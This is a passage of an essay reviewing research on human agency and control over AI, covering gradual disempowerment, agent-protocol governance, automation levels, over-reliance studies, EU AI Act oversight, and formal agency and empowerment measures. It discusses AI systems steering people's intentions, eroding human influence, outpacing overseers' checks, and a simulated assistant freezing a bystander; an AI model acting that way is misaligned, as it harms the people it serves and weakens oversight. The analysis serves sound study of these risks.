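Losing work can make a person freer. A call-centre worker who reads from a script for eight hours a day has little agency at work. If she received the same income without having to work, she could study, look after her father or take a job she liked better. By Sen's standard, she would have more real freedoms, and she would have less reason to put up with an employer who dictates every word.

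A rich enough economy could afford to replace workers' lost wages. Suppose output doubles from 100 to 200 while labour's share falls from 60 to 10 per cent. Total wages fall from 60 to 20, and the owners of capital receive 180. A tax of about 22 per cent on that income would raise the 40 needed to make up the loss and leave the owners with 140, compared with 40 before.

Siddarth and colleagues support redistribution but doubt that governments would carry it out. They don't find promises of it credible from companies that are doing little to share power now. They argue that the payments politicians have proposed would make up for only a small part of the income shifted to owners, and that firms with enough market power could take some of the money back by raising prices. Brynjolfsson worries that people who live on redistributed income have nothing to bargain with because, unlike workers,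 they can't strike.

Pensioners are a counterexample to the strongest version of this worry. They live largely on transfers and cannot strike, yet governments in many democracies are afraid to cut their pensions because they vote. But it may matter that pensioners once worked for their entitlement, and that the workers who pay for it expect to grow old themselves. In a society where hardly anyone worked, people would have to rely on their votes alone.

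### Why institutions serve people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that votes alone would probably not be enough. They observe that economies, governments and cultures mostly give people things they want, though far from perfectly. People bring this about partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But institutions also serve people because they need people to function, and Kulveit and colleagues think this second reason is easy to overlook because it has always applied.

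Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. If AI replaces that work, people will have less to spend, so firms will have less reason to produce what people want. AI systems will also take over more of the decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers that people still make.

Governments raise most of their revenue from taxes on people, so they have an interest in an educated and productive population. They also need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials to carry out the law, who use their own judgement. A government that taxed AI companies, policed its streets with machines and automated its offices would not need its citizens for any of this. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a *rentier state*, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can be less attentive to its citizens.

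Culture depends on people because an idea or a song can spread only if somebody adopts it and passes it on. A belief that ruins the communities that hold it therefore tends to disappear with them. If AI systems also write, select and pass on ideas, a harmful ideology could keep spreading even after it has ruined those communities.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions cannot be relied on to correct each other, because influence can flow in harmful directions too. Tobacco companies, for example, used their wealth to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking. Fixing one problem may also create another. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, it solves the economic problem but leaves them dependent on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Redistribution would then work only as long as the government remained willing to pay.

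This could happen without anyone intending it or any AI system rebelling. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision will lose customers to a faster one, and a country that does the same may fall behind its rivals. The result could be *relative* disempowerment, in which people live comfortably while their share of influence shrinks, or *absolute* disempowerment, in which they cannot secure land, energy or food. Both differ from the distortions that Sharma and colleagues looked for in conversations with Claude, because a person could see her situation accurately, know her own values and still be unable to affect anything.

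### Need, votes and resistance

The weakest step in this argument is from being needed to having influence. Being needed does not guarantee good treatment. Plantation owners in the American South depended completely on enslaved people, yet gave them no vote and hardly any rights. Nor is being needed always necessary for good treatment, since many states spend heavily on small children and severely disabled people, who contribute little to revenue or the army.

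Kulveit and colleagues could accept both examples and state their claim more precisely. Being needed gives people influence when they are also free to refuse, as a striking worker or a disobedient soldier is. Slaveholders used violence to take that freedom away. AI would leave people free to refuse, but their refusal would no longer harm anyone else. States do support some people they don't need, but those people have relatives and sympathisers who work, vote and serve. If everyone became unnecessary, the position of those dependants might weaken too.

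Rentier states give the theory some support, but the evidence is mixed. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it remained one. Courts, parties, a free press and the habit of voting can evidently survive after a government stops depending on its citizens for money. A country that already has strong institutions when AI replaces most work may therefore do much better than one that does not. However, Norway still needs its people as soldiers, officials and workers, so its experience does not show whether these institutions would survive if a government no longer needed people in those roles.

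In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection, that in scenarios of this kind technology drives events while society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process down. Yet people act on how they interpret events. If they expect AI to take their power, they could organise against it long before it does, just as depositors who hear a rumour that a bank will fail can cause the failure by withdrawing their money. Jedlička calls such a break in social life, caused by the anticipation of very advanced AI, a *social singularity*.

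The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they give a reason to doubt it, since anyone who holds back loses out to competitors. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's idea that technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. But that decision is not very free if everyone who stays outside loses their market or their security. Still, Jedlička is right that the strength of this pressure should be an open question, since countries have sometimes agreed to restrict weapons that each had a reason to build.

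His argument also implies that the future is less predictable, but not necessarily safer. He expects AI to bring major social conflict, which could leave people with more control over the technology or with much less.

Neither side has much direct evidence. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which AI does most work, but admit that it is hard to measure how well an institution serves people now, let alone whether AI has made it worse. They suggest tracking the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, the share of popular culture that people create and the complexity of new laws. The historical baseline is also disputed. Kulveit and colleagues write that labour's share of American income has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century, while Siddarth and colleagues report a significant fall that accelerated after 2000. If the fall is real, researchers could already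 check whether workers' political influence declined with it. Until someone does such work, gradual disempowerment is a plausible forecast, not an observed effect of AI.

### Who writes the rules for AI agents

The same problem is easier to observe on a smaller scale. People who use AI agents depend on somebody to write the technical rules about what the agents may do. In *Agentic AI*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) look for clues in four older technologies that were also promoted as acting for their users: ad blockers, recommender systems, automated financial advisers and spam filters.

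In 2019, Google announced a change to how extensions work in its Chrome browser. Ad blockers had been able to inspect each request a web page made and cancel it. Under the new design, they had to give the browser a list of rules in advance, and Google limited the number of rules. Google did not ban any ad blocker, and it gave security and speed as its reasons. But Google also sells more of this advertising than any other company, and its engineers had decided what users could block through the design of the software. Users who disagreed could switch to Firefox, where the ad blocker uBlock Origin still works in full, but the new rules still applied to everyone who stayed with Chrome.

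Spam filters show how people can benefit individually from a technology while losing collective influence over it. Around 2000, volunteers kept public lists of addresses that sent spam. Their criteria were fairly open, and listed senders could dispute their inclusion. As spammers became more professional, large email companies replaced the lists with software trained on data that only they had. Much less spam reached people's inboxes, but small senders now often cannot find out why their messages don't arrive, and the main industry body that coordinates standards meets in private and restricts its membership.

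Most people would surely give up some influence for better filtering, and the volunteers' lists had faults, such as blocking whole ranges of addresses because of a few abusers. Gamba and colleagues do not claim that the loss of influence was necessary for better filtering, or that the four cases could settle that question. But the case does establish that satisfaction with a service is a poor measure of whether its users could change it.

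From these cases, they derive three conditions under which people can challenge the rules as a group. Outsiders must be able to see enough to judge what the system is doing. The group needs some infrastructure that the dominant company does not control, as ad blockers had in Firefox. And there must be a formal way to contest decisions.

AI agents meet these conditions only in part. Most of them connect to other services through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. Anthropic gave it to the new Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. Anyone can read the standard, propose changes and run their own software with it. But most people use agents hosted by a company that decides which services the agent may contact. The foundation's governing board consists of AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. User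 organisations have no formal standing, and someone harmed by a change to the standard has no procedure for challenging it.

Suppose Marta asks such an agent to find her a flat. She sets the aim and can reject any flat it suggests. If its provider does not let it contact a site with cheaper flats, the agent won't show them to her, even if it follows her instructions faithfully. Training it to respect her values would not help, because the restriction lies outside the model. This harm is still hypothetical, and Gamba and colleagues may overstate the board's role in it. The board powers they list cover investment, budgets and membership, while proposals to change the standard go through a public process. A provider's choice of permitted services may affect Marta more than anything the foundation decides.

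They recommend giving representatives of users and the public formal standing in the foundation and a way to challenge changes to the standard that harm users. They also want outside parties to be able to inspect what agents do, and a legal duty towards users like the one financial advisers owe their clients. Part of this has precedent in the work of the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the development of internet standards and has advised that protocol decisions should favour end users when interests conflict.

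Such a rule is harder to apply when the conflict is between users. A tenant may want her agent to find every complaint about a landlord, while the landlord may want his agent to get old complaints removed. Gamba and colleagues acknowledge that they have no method for deciding between users in such cases.

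## Designing for automation and human control together

An AI assistant could find Marta a few flats, recommend one or sign the lease, and designers have long treated these as steps on a single scale. In 1978, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank divided automation into ten levels. Applied to Marta's lease, they look like this:

| Level | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, so Marta finds and rents a flat herself |
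| 2 | Lists all the available flats |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Signs the lease if Marta approves |
| 6 | Signs unless she objects within a set time |
| 7 | Signs, then tells her |
| 8 | Signs, and tells her only if she asks |
| 9 | Signs, and tells her only if its program finds a reason to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores her |

The adviser described earlier works at about level 3, and the steward at level 7. Each step up this scale gives the machine more of the decision, so more automation always means less human control. The US Society of Automotive Engineers adopted a similar scale for self-driving cars, with six levels from no automation to full autonomy.

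The scale makes a designer specify who decides, but it treats the many decisions involved in renting a flat as one. In 2000, Sheridan and two colleagues divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An assistant could then do all of Marta's searching and leave the choosing to her. According to Shneiderman, Sheridan also said that year that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

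### Two dimensions instead of one

Shneiderman had repeated the one-dimensional view in his own textbook before he rejected it. His 2020 framework puts automation on one axis and human control on the other, which gives four groups of devices:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Piano, bicycle | Phone camera |
| Low human control | Mousetrap, clock | Airbag, pacemaker |

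An airbag has to open before the driver can decide anything, so its makers must test it thoroughly. A pianist wants little automation because she enjoys mastering the instrument. Shneiderman groups mousetraps and land mines together as devices that do one simple thing. A phone camera adjusts the focus and exposure and compensates for a shaking hand, but the photographer still frames the picture, sees what she will get and can touch the screen to correct the focus if the camera has picked a bush instead of her friend.

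The two schemes use "control" differently. For Sheridan and Verplank, a person controls a decision by making it. Shneiderman considers a person in control if they can get the result they want, even if the machine makes hundreds of small decisions. His view is close to the earlier account of delegation, and it explains how automation and control can increase together. He calls for objective measures of both, but these do not yet exist, so he places each device by judgement.

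Ben Shneiderman describes four ways to give morphine to patients in severe pain. The first is a plain drip that delivers a fixed amount. The second is a more automated device that chooses the dose using the time of day and body sensors, although these cannot measure how much pain the patient feels. The third gives a dose when the patient squeezes a trigger, with a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes to prevent overdoses. The fourth, which he prefers, keeps the trigger but uses machine learning to choose the dose, explains the limits to the patient and lets a hospital control centre monitor hundreds of devices. He classes this design as high in both automation and human control. The patient may well get better relief from it, but software now chooses a dose that she controlled herself, up to a limit, in the third design. This makes the fourth design hard to place on a single axis of human control,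 because she has gained control over her pain but lost some over her medicine.

### Too much automation and too much control

Excessive automation is one of two danger zones that Shneiderman warns designers about. His main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019. Its MCAS software could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. The designers believed MCAS could not fail, so the manual did not mention it and pilots were not trained to override it. MCAS did not meet two of the conditions for delegation, because pilots could not understand what it was doing or easily take the task back. This was arguably a greater fault than the amount of automation, since airliners already had much more elaborate autopilots.

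Too much human control lets people make deadly mistakes. Some cars therefore have a lock that stops a drunk driver from starting the engine, and some railways have equipment that prevents trains from taking curves too fast. On many aircraft, pilots can engage reverse thrust only when the plane is on the ground. These devices take some agency from the operator to protect everyone else.

### Tools and teammates

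Shneiderman also rejects the idea that computers are teammates, collaborators or partners. He thinks designers who give up this idea are more likely to exploit the ways computers differ from people, such as their sophisticated algorithms and advanced sensors. He wants to keep human responsibility clear, and the word "teammate" can blur it, since a program cannot answer for a mistake the way a colleague can. He questions IBM's advice that a system should "endear itself to the user".

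Researchers can favour human-AI teams without thinking that a computer resembles a colleague. Some call a person and a machine a team only because they want to know whether the two do better together than either does alone. Others are interested in coordination. Matthew Johnson and colleagues, for example, want machines that people can observe, predict and direct. Shneiderman cites their 2014 work as an example of the view he rejects, but he wants nearly the same thing, designs that are comprehensible, predictable and controllable. In *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, Herrmann (2024) accepts AI as a possible member of "hybrid teams", but wants people to be able to negotiate its role and always know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine.

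Calling an AI a teammate rather than a tool probably makes little difference. *Human Agency, Causality, and the Human Computer Interface in High-Stakes Artificial Intelligence* (Hattab, 2026) cites research in which AI improved people's performance but left them with a worse understanding of how well they were doing. Neither label solved this problem. The distinction matters more when a system takes the initiative, because a good colleague may start a job that nobody assigned, but most people would consider a tool that did so faulty.

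### Explanations

The power to overrule a machine is useful only if people use it at the right times. *Over-reliance* means accepting an AI system's output when one's own judgement or further checking would have led to a better result. Many researchers hoped explanations would reduce over-reliance, because people could reject an answer if the reason for it made no sense.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested with 1,626 people whether a person and an AI together make better decisions than either alone. In earlier studies the AI had usually been much more accurate than the participants, who could do well by always agreeing with it. This study used questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. In one task, people judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative. They were right 82 per cent of the time alone, and the AI was right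 84 per cent of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and how confident it was were right 89 per cent of the time. Also highlighting the words behind the AI's answer did not improve accuracy (88 per cent). Explanations made people more likely to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong.

Better explanations did not help much either. On questions from the American law school admission test, participants did no better with explanations handwritten by a researcher than with a confidence score. Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI misjudged a review, highlighting the key words raised people's accuracy by 5 per cent, possibly because most people could spot those mistakes unaided. The benefit may not extend to a hospital that buys AI for the cases its doctors find hardest, since the doctors would be less able to spot the mistakes themselves.

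The participants also learned after every answer whether they had been right. A bank clerk who approves an AI system's loan decisions may wait years to find out, so she has much less chance to learn when to distrust it.

Hattab thinks explanations disappoint because common methods only identify the features that counted most towards the AI's answer. A doctor who learns that "fever" counted most still does not know whether the fever caused the condition or what would change the diagnosis. Hattab wants an interface that shows how uncertain the system is and lets the doctor exclude a factor, try another hypothesis or override the result. The success of the confidence score in the beer reviews gives some support for showing uncertainty. The rest of the proposal is untested, and Hattab admits that it needs better methods for identifying causes.

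### Making people think first

A *cognitive forcing function* is a design that makes people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that identified it correctly three times out of four. One design made them answer first and then let them revise. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, and the third showed the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

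| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced thinking more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, though people working alone still did much better on those questions. It did not improve overall accuracy, which suggests that people also rejected some good suggestions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. A doctor might accept sometimes doubting the AI when it is right if that prevents an unnecessary operation.

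Participants found the forced designs more complex. Across the experiment, people who liked and trusted the system more also tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that chooses designs by user satisfaction might therefore drop the ones that protect users best. The benefit was also uneven. On the full task, which included picking the best replacement, people who enjoy hard thinking improved from 2 to 11 per cent when the AI was wrong. Other people improved from 3 to 6 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

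These participants were online workers doing a short task with little at stake. Recent trials of language models in ordinary work are more realistic, but they seldom test the effect of the design. In the Kenyan trial described earlier, the officers wrote their own notes before the model commented on them, much as some of Buçinca and colleagues' participants had to choose before seeing the AI's advice. But no group of officers saw the model's advice before writing, so the trial cannot show whether this order contributed to their better diagnoses.

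### Giving workers a say

Confidence scores and forced thinking help individual users. Herrmann draws on an older tradition called socio-technical design, which treats software, workers and the organisation of their work as one system that the workers keep changing as they use it. A team can choose between AI systems and decide at which step to use one and whether to pass on its output. Workers can interrupt part of a process and control it closely for a while without shutting down the rest. Colleagues help explain how the AI behaves, so users do not have to rely on the software alone for explanations. Even people affected only indirectly can help shape the system's results or veto them.

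The call-centre company consulted its workers only about improving their tool. Under Herrmann's approach, they would also have a say in whether they had to follow its script.

The evidence for this approach is limited. Herrmann reviewed 18 papers on guidelines and used them to revise an earlier list of principles, which researchers had checked against 306 problems in 13 cases. Only one of those cases involved AI. Herrmann did not compare teams that had these powers with teams that lacked them.

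### Research led by an AI system

A photographer can check a picture in a second, but control is harder to keep when a system works for hours or when many copies of it work at once. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

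If the figures are roughly right, automation rose very quickly, but they do not show what happened to human control. A researcher could supervise by setting the question, understanding the results and reversing the bad ones, or by approving a summary she had barely read. Shneiderman accepts high automation with little human control for predictable tasks, but thinks that complex and poorly understood tasks need plenty of both. Research is a demanding case for his framework because it is among the least predictable kinds of work.

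Suppose an AI agent makes 200 choices during a long experiment, and a researcher would object to 1 per cent of such choices if she saw them. The chance that the finished work contains nothing she would object to is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

If she checks after every 20 choices instead, each batch has an 82 per cent chance of needing no correction, and she can fix a bad choice before much other work depends on it. Shneiderman similarly recommends small, reversible actions and regular reports of progress. However, the checks interrupt her ten times, which reduces the time she saves by delegating.

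Large numbers of AI agents create a different problem. Suppose she supervises 40 of them, each delivers one result an hour, and a proper check takes 15 minutes. She can check only 4 results in 40. If 2 per cent of all results contain the same serious fault, and she checks at random and always recognises it, the chance that she finds it within an eight-hour day is

1 − 0.98³² ≈ 0.48

After a 40-hour week, the chance is 96 per cent. By then the AI agents have delivered 1,600 results, about 32 of them faulty. She can correct the cause and withdraw the faulty results, so she has reasonable control over the research as a whole, though not over each result. But if a faulty result has already done permanent damage, finding the fault on Friday is too late, as it was for Wiener's factory owner and his bottles.

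Automation can therefore increase the researcher's control over what gets studied, since 40 AI agents let her pursue questions she would never have had time for. But it reduces her control over how each study proceeds unless checking becomes faster too. Other AI systems could do some of the checking, but she would need to know how reliable they were, and they might miss the same faults. To judge whether Anthropic's researchers kept control, an outsider would need to know how often they changed an aim, caught a mistake or reversed a result.

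### Human oversight in European law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong;
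- remain aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match made by a system that identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

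None of these duties applies yet. The main ones were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, as The National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

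### Whether people can oversee these systems

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that such policies can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws and other policy documents, including the original proposal for the AI Act. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion and 7 required "meaningful" human involvement. He found little evidence that people could do what any of these policies required.

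People often trust these systems when they should not. London police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they actually were. People also overrule them in harmful ways. American judges frequently reject an algorithm's advice to release a defendant before trial, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

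Green argues that promising human oversight gives the public a false sense of security if overseers catch few mistakes. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because, it said, he would have received the same one without the program. But such a program is useful only if it changes some sentences. It then has to be good enough to justify those changes, and letting judges keep their discretion does not improve it.

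Green proposes that a government agency should have to justify an algorithm in writing before using it. The agency would need evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that the people overseeing it can improve the results, and the public would have to be able to review and approve the justification. People could still approve a bad system, but they would be judging its overall record, which is easier than spotting a single wrong answer in a busy office.

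One reply is that people can learn to oversee AI. In *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, Xie and Cullen (2025) criticise laws for requiring oversight without treating it as an ability people have to develop, and they propose teaching it in schools, professional training and adult education. They offer no data, and Green cites research in which people continued to over-rely on automation even after training and explicit instructions to verify it. Training may therefore help but not be enough.

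The evidence is also less one-sided than Green's conclusion. He mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. A person who is less accurate than the machine can also still help if she makes different mistakes, although Green considers it close to impossible for people to check a system that outperforms them. The people judging beer reviews helped even though the AI was slightly better than they were. Whether people help has to be tested for each system, which supports Green's demand for evidence.

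Oversight can serve purposes other than accuracy. A man who has lost his benefits may want somebody to listen to his circumstances and take responsibility for the decision, which was Weizenbaum's concern. A reviewer with the time and power to change decisions can do this even if she does not make them more accurate on average.

The final version of Article 14 addresses part of Green's objection, because it requires companies to design for *effective* oversight and explicitly mentions over-reliance. But overseers who know about this bias can still be affected by it, and the article sets no minimum share of mistakes that they must catch.

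### Who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applies the term to people who absorb the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the technology's reputation. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water's level, so the operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full and misled them.

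In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, the automation handed control to the pilots, and one of them wrongly pulled the nose up. When the angle became extreme, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. The warning came back whenever the pilots began to correct the mistake. All 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them.

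An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off because Uber's system was driving. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

Elish does not claim that operators always get the blame when automated systems fail. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on the software and its manufacturer. By the time the public heard of the accidents, investigators had spent months tracing the cause. Operators can also deserve some of the blame. The Uber driver was looking down before the crash, but that does not excuse the people who left the car without emergency braking.

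Dividing blame fairly requires a record of who decided what. Shneiderman recommends detailed logs like those flight recorders keep, internal reviews of near misses, and outside checks by regulators, auditors and insurers. These measures also make safety depend less on the person at the controls.

Article 14 could help with this because it gives the companies that build AI systems their own duty, and a court could ask whether anyone could have overseen the system as designed. But European law also requires organisations that use these systems to appoint an overseer. Suppose a hospital gives a nurse 30 seconds to approve each of an AI system's recommendations. She has the authority to reject any of them, but if one she approves harms a patient, her signature will be on it.

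## Measuring agency and making it an objective

Some researchers would rather not depend on hurried human overseers. They want engineers to make people's agency part of an AI system's objective, or at least to test for it before release, and both approaches require a numerical measure of agency.

### When an AI system shapes what people intend

Much work on AI safety aims at *intent alignment*, or building AI systems that do what the people they serve intend. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that this is not enough, because an AI system can change what people intend. Suppose a company trains an assistant to fulfil as many of a woman's wishes as possible. The assistant can improve its record by getting better at fulfilling them or by steering her towards wishes that are easier to fulfil, such as jobs and holidays it can find quickly.

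Mitelut and colleagues expect very capable systems to drift towards steering people into simpler goals, since this takes less computation than solving their hardest problems. This could happen even if the system doesn't lie or seek power. People might not notice, because they can feel in control when they are not.

One objection is that people already intend to stay in charge of their lives. Someone who asks for a cure for cancer does not intend to give up her freedom in return. Mitelut and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that agency has to be a separate goal with its own weight. Whether they are right depends on what "intent" means. If it means what a person approves of at the time, an AI system can influence it, and their worry is justified. If it means what the person would still want after learning how the system had influenced her, a system that followed her intent would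 already have to avoid steering her covertly. But approval is much easier to collect than this kind of reflection, so the worry applies to how companies usually train chatbots.

### A formula for agency

In the formal proposal, a person has a set of goals *g*₁ to *g*ₖ, all of which would promote her well-being. A function *f* scores each goal by how much it would contribute and how able she is to achieve it. Her total agency is the sum:

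*F* = *f*(*g*₁) + *f*(*g*₂) + … + *f*(*g*ₖ)

After every action, the system recalculates *F*. It then chooses the action with the highest total of expected human approval and remaining agency across everyone it affects.

Suppose a student could become a nurse, a musician or a farmer, with a score of 5 for each. An AI system has a plan that would make her an outstanding nurse, raising that score to 16, but would rule out the other two careers. Her total would rise from 15 to 16, so a system that maximised the simple sum would choose the plan. Mitelut and colleagues want to prevent such trades, so when a goal's score falls, they multiply the new score by a penalty factor. As written, the penalty does nothing here, because the lost careers now score 0, and 0 multiplied by any factor is still 0. A negative factor would be even worse, since it would penalise a system for reducing a goal from 5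 to 4 but not for reducing it to 0. Subtracting a penalty for the amount lost would work better. If one extra point were subtracted for each point lost, the plan would score 16 − 10 = 6, which is below the original 15, and the system would reject it.

The bigger difficulty is who supplies *f*. Mitelut and colleagues think that AI systems must increasingly supply it, because people cannot foresee the effects of very complex actions. But a system that decides which of a person's goals are good for her has much of the power that the steward has over Marta. Mitelut and colleagues even concede that AI systems that choose people's goals for them might be safer, and better for well-being, than systems that pursue the goals people choose.

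### How a small push can narrow choices

Mitelut and colleagues also simulated an honest adviser. A simulated person repeatedly picks one of four actions at random. The actions pay 1 point every time, 4 points a quarter of the time, 10 points a tenth of the time, or 100 points once in a hundred, so they all pay 1 point on average. An AI system watches 10,000 picks and keeps a running estimate of each action's value. It should rate all four equally, but recent luck skewed its estimates. Over ten runs, it rated the 10-point action best 31 per cent of the time and the 100-point action best only 18 per cent of the time.

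In another version, the value the person places on each of the four actions drifts at random, and she keeps using all of them. The researchers then added an AI system that recommends the action it predicts she will value most, and each recommendation makes her value that action slightly more. This effect is only 1/200 as large as the random influences, yet she increasingly chooses a single action.

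This can happen because random pushes mostly cancel out, while steady ones add up. If each push is randomly +1 or −1, 10,000 of them typically move a value by about 100. The same number of pushes of 1/200 in one direction moves it by 50, and each gain makes the same recommendation more likely next time.

The result depends on the assumption that recommendations change what people value, which the simulation cannot test. All four actions also remain open to the person, so she loses something closer to authenticity than to agency in Prunkl's sense. She may not have lost even that, since many people make the same choice every day, such as what to eat for breakfast, without being manipulated. The simulation does show why a company could miss the problem. The person's total reward goes up because the system has raised the value of the action she now prefers, so a test based on reward would count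 this as a success.

A hard limit on how far the system could shift her values kept more of the actions in use, a result that Mitelut and colleagues call trivial. They admit that they have not shown how to make a system pursue agency faithfully, that predicting the effects on everyone may be impossible to compute, and that the extra work would slow AI down. As a stopgap, they suggest checking each action against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This check would rule out arbitrary arrest, but not an assistant that gradually narrows the range of jobs someone thinks are worth wanting.

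### Empowerment and the four rooms

An older measure does not require anyone to judge which goals are good. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined *empowerment* as the channel capacity between a person's (or robot's) actions and the states that result. Channel capacity is a term from the theory of communication for the most information that can pass through a line. Here it measures how far someone's actions can determine what happens:

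empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*), where *I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S*|*A*)

*H*(*S*) is an observer's uncertainty about the resulting state before learning which action the person took, and *H*(*S*|*A*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference, *I*(*A*; *S*), is the *mutual information*. The maximum is taken over all the ways she could choose her actions, such as picking each one equally often.

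Suppose a woman can choose between four doors, each leading to a different room. If she picks each door equally often, the observer faces four equally likely results, which is log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty. Learning which door she picked removes all of it, so her empowerment is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If someone locks two of the doors, her empowerment falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If each of the two remaining doors also leads to the wrong room 10 per cent of the time, it falls to about 0.53 bits. If a machine sends her to one of the four rooms at random whichever door she picks, her empowerment is zero, because her choice doesn't affect where she ends up.

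The measure therefore reflects control and not just variety, but it leaves out what the rooms are worth. Four identical cells give her 2 bits, as do a kitchen, a library, a bedroom and a garden, and a prison with eight identical cells would give her 3. The measure also leaves out whether her aims are her own. If someone had convinced her that the garden was dangerous, she would still have 2 bits, because she could go there if she wanted to. Elster's fox would gain empowerment from a ladder he had no wish to climb. Finally, the measure covers what she could do with perfect knowledge, so she still has 2 bits even if the doors have no labels and she has no idea where they lead.

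### Helping one person at another's expense

The measure appeals to engineers because it lets an AI system help someone without guessing what she wants. In *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner consider this promising for caregiving, where the aim may be a person's general autonomy rather than help with a particular task. But a care home has more than one resident, and in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to a bystander when an assistant serves only one user.

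They used simulated grids of 25 squares containing walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each try to reach a target square, which moves after they reach it. The researchers trained one kind of assistant to increase the user's empowerment over the next three steps and another to work out the user's goal and help with it. They then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table gives the share of 100 generated layouts in which the bystander was worse off:

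| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants harmed the bystander by standing on his target, and others by building a narrow passage and standing in it. In the condition that produced the 96 per cent, the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander whenever he tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated his movements as noise. The other assistant assumed that the bystander moved at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to stop him.

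Most of these rates are less alarming than they look. They measure how often the bystander lost something, not how much he lost, and an assistant as likely to help him as to harm him would score about 50 per cent. They also compare the trained assistant with one that acts at random. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped behind a box in a corner, and the trained assistant leaves him there. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes free him by accident, although he is no worse off than he would be with no assistant.

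The 96 per cent is much harder to explain away. The contrast with 27 per cent also shows that the outcome depended on the goal the researchers gave the assistant, not just on its power. Greater capability made the bystander safer under one goal but, once it included the ability to freeze him, far less safe under the other.

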